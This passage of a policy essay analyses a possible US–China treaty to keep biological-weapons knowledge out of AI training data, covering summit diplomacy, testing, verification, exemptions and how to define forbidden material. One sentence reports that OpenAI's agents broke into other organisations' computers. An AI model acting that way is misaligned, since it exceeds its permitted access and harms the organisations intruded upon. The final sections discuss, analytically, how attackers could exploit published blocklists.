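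At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither training data nor biological weapons. The same day, Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

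Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Bessent described a more definite understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

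That promise is fairly easy to make, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war by itself. But a promise to keep knowledge out of military models could deprive each side of something it wanted, and neither could tell whether the other had kept its word.

Domestic politics would also make a treaty difficult. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and Trump's opponents won control of both chambers of Congress in November. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times preview, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

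### Amodei's case for global testing

Several published proposals, including the Singapore Consensus on shared filters, MIRI's draft agreement and the Biosecurity Data Levels, contain part of a treaty on training data but do not include a ban. Lewis describes a possible promise by American, Chinese and Russian leaders not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. Such a promise would restrict how models are used but not what they are trained on.

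In a post on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei called for compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would look for biological and cyber risks and for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, as he had argued earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries that biology may favour attackers, since a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to prepare.

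Unlike a data ban, compulsory testing would let each company choose how to make its models safe, such as by filtering or using removable modules. Testing an open-weight model after its release would be too late, but Amodei does not explain who would test a Chinese company's unreleased model, or why either government would trust the other's results.

Amodei also doesn't expect testing to deal with his greatest fear, which is that China or another authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the army and security services. To prevent this, he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips and stop large-scale distillation of American models. He therefore hopes that China will cooperate on biology while the United States tries to hold back China's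 AI industry.

### Whether the two governments share a fear

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains why such a combination could cause trouble, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on facts, that they tend to assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Paxton notes that Amodei and several American politicians want to keep China from sharing in America's AI gains, while leading figures warn that AI could end humanity. China might see this as a threat and begin to suspect that the United States also wants biological weapons, even if American laboratories had changed nothing. Each side would then see the other's precautions as preparations for an attack.

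A treaty on training data could make this suspicion worse. If American negotiators asked Chinese companies to leave out virology while American government laboratories kept unfiltered models, Chinese officials could reasonably see an attempt to preserve a lead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while keeping its own technological advantage. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but Trump's refusal to "open it up" supports Cui's interpretation. So does the timing of new American limits on China's access to AI chips, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

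Lewis thinks states will agree only if both sides strongly fear the same thing. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed them how close they were to another. Nothing comparable has happened with AI and biology. Covid-19 could have given the United States and China a common fear of pandemics, but they quarrelled over its origin instead. The White House maintains a web page blaming a laboratory leak, and Beijing rejects the accusation. The talks of 2026 fit Lewis's argument quite well, because they produced a channel for AI incidents after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

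The two governments may, however, already be close enough on terrorism for a limited agreement. China's AI safety framework recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, partly for fear of extremists. That recommendation is better evidence for Amodei's view than his own argument, which infers China's willingness from its interests.

### Confidence-building measures

If a treaty is out of reach, the governments could still exchange information voluntarily. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) recommends judging the US–China talks as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce misunderstandings without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. According to the article, great powers are unlikely to accept limits on AI while its military value is so uncertain, and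 the September agreements include no means of verification or enforcement.

Governments could apply such a measure to training data by exchanging reports each year. Each report would describe how a country's companies filter biology out of training data, how often the filters fail, and how the country's open-weight models score on an agreed proxy test. Nobody would have to reveal a forbidden paper or a model's parameters. The exchange would fit Bessent's plan to share testing practices, and each side could check the other's scores by downloading and testing the models.

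Such reports are easy to neglect. The Biological Weapons Convention has had a similar system since the late 1980s, in which parties are supposed to send in yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, but for decades fewer than half did so. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under a European agreement. But the War on the Rocks article points out that when a country departs from agreed behaviour, this can give other countries an early warning. If a country had reported on its filters for years and suddenly stopped, its rivals would at least know where to direct their intelligence agencies.

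### What each government could gain by cheating

The temptation to cheat depends on who will use the model.

| Kind of model | Benefit of leaving the knowledge out | Temptation to cheat | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Denies help to criminals everywhere | Small: some scientific users | Yes, by testing and retraining a copy |
| Closed commercial | Limits the damage if safeguards fail or someone steals the parameters | Moderate: customers in medicine and biology | Only with the developer's help |
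| Secret state model | Little benefit to the owner | Large: defence, intelligence or weapons work | Hardly at all |

With open-weight models, each government's best choice depends on the other's. If both countries' companies filter their training data, criminals lose a source of help and both countries are safer. If only one country's companies filter, criminals can download the other country's models, and the companies that filter lose scientific customers without making anyone safer. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating if it can trust the other to cooperate. A treaty could easily provide that trust, because anyone can test an open-weight model.

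Secret models are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. A government will want an unfiltered model for defence if its rival has one, and may gain an advantage from one if its rival does not. Both might be safer if neither had one, but neither can rely on the other's promise.

The advantage may be small, since Paxton and Lewis both regard biological weapons as unpredictable in use. But a government could also have innocent reasons to want an unfiltered model, such as designing vaccines or working out what an attacker might try.

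Punishment would not change this calculation much. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain. If Shavit's random chip inspections had only a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing a small fine-tuning run within a year, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain, which is hard to imagine between nuclear powers. Spies and defectors would raise the chance of detection, although in the Soviet case they took many years to expose the cheating.

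### Exemptions for state laboratories

Governments would almost certainly demand an exemption for defensive work. The Biological Weapons Convention already allows states to keep biological agents for protective purposes, and outsiders have found it hard to judge which work qualifies. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials called this defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. An unfiltered AI model would cause the same argument, because a model that helps a scientist prepare a vaccine might also help them design a weapon.

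A treaty with no exemption for governments would probably either fail to attract the major powers or encourage them to lie. An unlimited exemption would leave governments unrestrained, but the treaty could still reduce the help available to criminals. As a reasonable compromise, each government could declare which laboratories held unfiltered models and how it protected the models, without showing anyone their parameters. The other parties could then ask about an undeclared laboratory if they learned of one.

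The exemption would need strict conditions to keep the knowledge from spreading. A company with a defence contract might train an unfiltered model for the army, then use its answers to train a public model. The treaty should therefore forbid developers from using an exempt model, or anything it writes about the listed subjects, to train a model outside the exemption. Theft would remain a serious danger, because a laboratory that can notice a missing vial of virus may not notice that someone has copied a file.

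### Countries outside the agreement

Lewis warns that every extra participant makes agreement harder. He doubts that talks should begin at the United Nations, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a role even if the United States and China start alone. But to keep dangerous knowledge from criminals, the agreement would have to cover every country whose companies publish capable models.

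In 2026 an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, but its coverage would shrink as training became cheaper. If costs fell threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite for computation, a developer could match today's $100 million model for about $1.2 million in four years. Companies and universities in dozens of countries could afford that.

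The parties could bar their businesses from buying or hosting models from countries that had not joined. This might put commercial pressure on foreign developers, but it would not keep the models from terrorists. Amodei makes the same point about banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

The UN Security Council could bind countries that never signed. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. The United States, Russia and China all voted for it. A similar resolution could require every state to prevent anyone from publishing AI models that contain listed weapons knowledge. It would probably have to exempt state laboratories to avoid a veto, and some governments would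 lack the expertise to enforce it.

### Defining the forbidden material

Negotiators could begin with the lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments that has coordinated export controls since 1985. The lists cover pathogens, toxins and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and each member enforces them through its own export licences. China and Russia are not members, but China's own export controls cover many of the same agents, so rival states can arrive at similar lists without joining the same group.

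The Australia Group controls some technical information as well as goods, but it exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. A rule on training data would mostly concern published science, which these exemptions cover. The group's lists therefore help with naming dangerous organisms, but not with deciding which publications about them may be used for training.

A list of organisms works reasonably well for genetic sequences, but applied to text it would remove medical advice about anthrax and histories of smallpox, and it could miss a dangerous method demonstrated on a harmless virus. A better definition would combine organisms with kinds of research. The US government did this in 2012, when it required extra review for seven kinds of experiment involving 15 agents and toxins, including work that would make an agent spread more easily. The Biosecurity Data Levels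 also classify data partly by the trait that researchers have measured.

Even this definition would leave many borderline papers, and developers in different countries would classify them differently. Negotiators might try to settle these cases by listing individual documents, but a list of the most useful papers would be dangerous even if every paper on it were already public. Unlike the name of a well-known pathogen, which gives an attacker very little information, such a list would save months of reading and expert judgement.

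Publishing hashes of the papers instead of their titles would not keep the list secret. An attacker could download millions of published papers, hash each one and look for matches. An ordinary computer could do this in hours. Hashes would also miss paraphrases and translations, so the list would be more useful to the attacker than to an honest developer.

A shared classifier would handle paraphrases better, but anyone who obtained it could run it over the scientific literature and read whatever it flagged. A more accurate classifier would be more useful to them. An attacker who ran the Deep Ignorance blocklist over that experiment's 410 million pretraining documents would have about 35 million flagged documents to search. The more selective classifier-based version would leave about 4 million, and a precise list might contain only 25,000.

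Negotiators would therefore have to choose between protecting legitimate biology and concealing which papers are dangerous. A broad filter hides the dangerous papers among harmless ones, but it removes more of the science that doctors and vaccine researchers need. A narrow filter removes less, but anyone who held it could see which papers are dangerous. Only a few trusted people could safely hold it, yet every developer covered by the treaty would need to use it.
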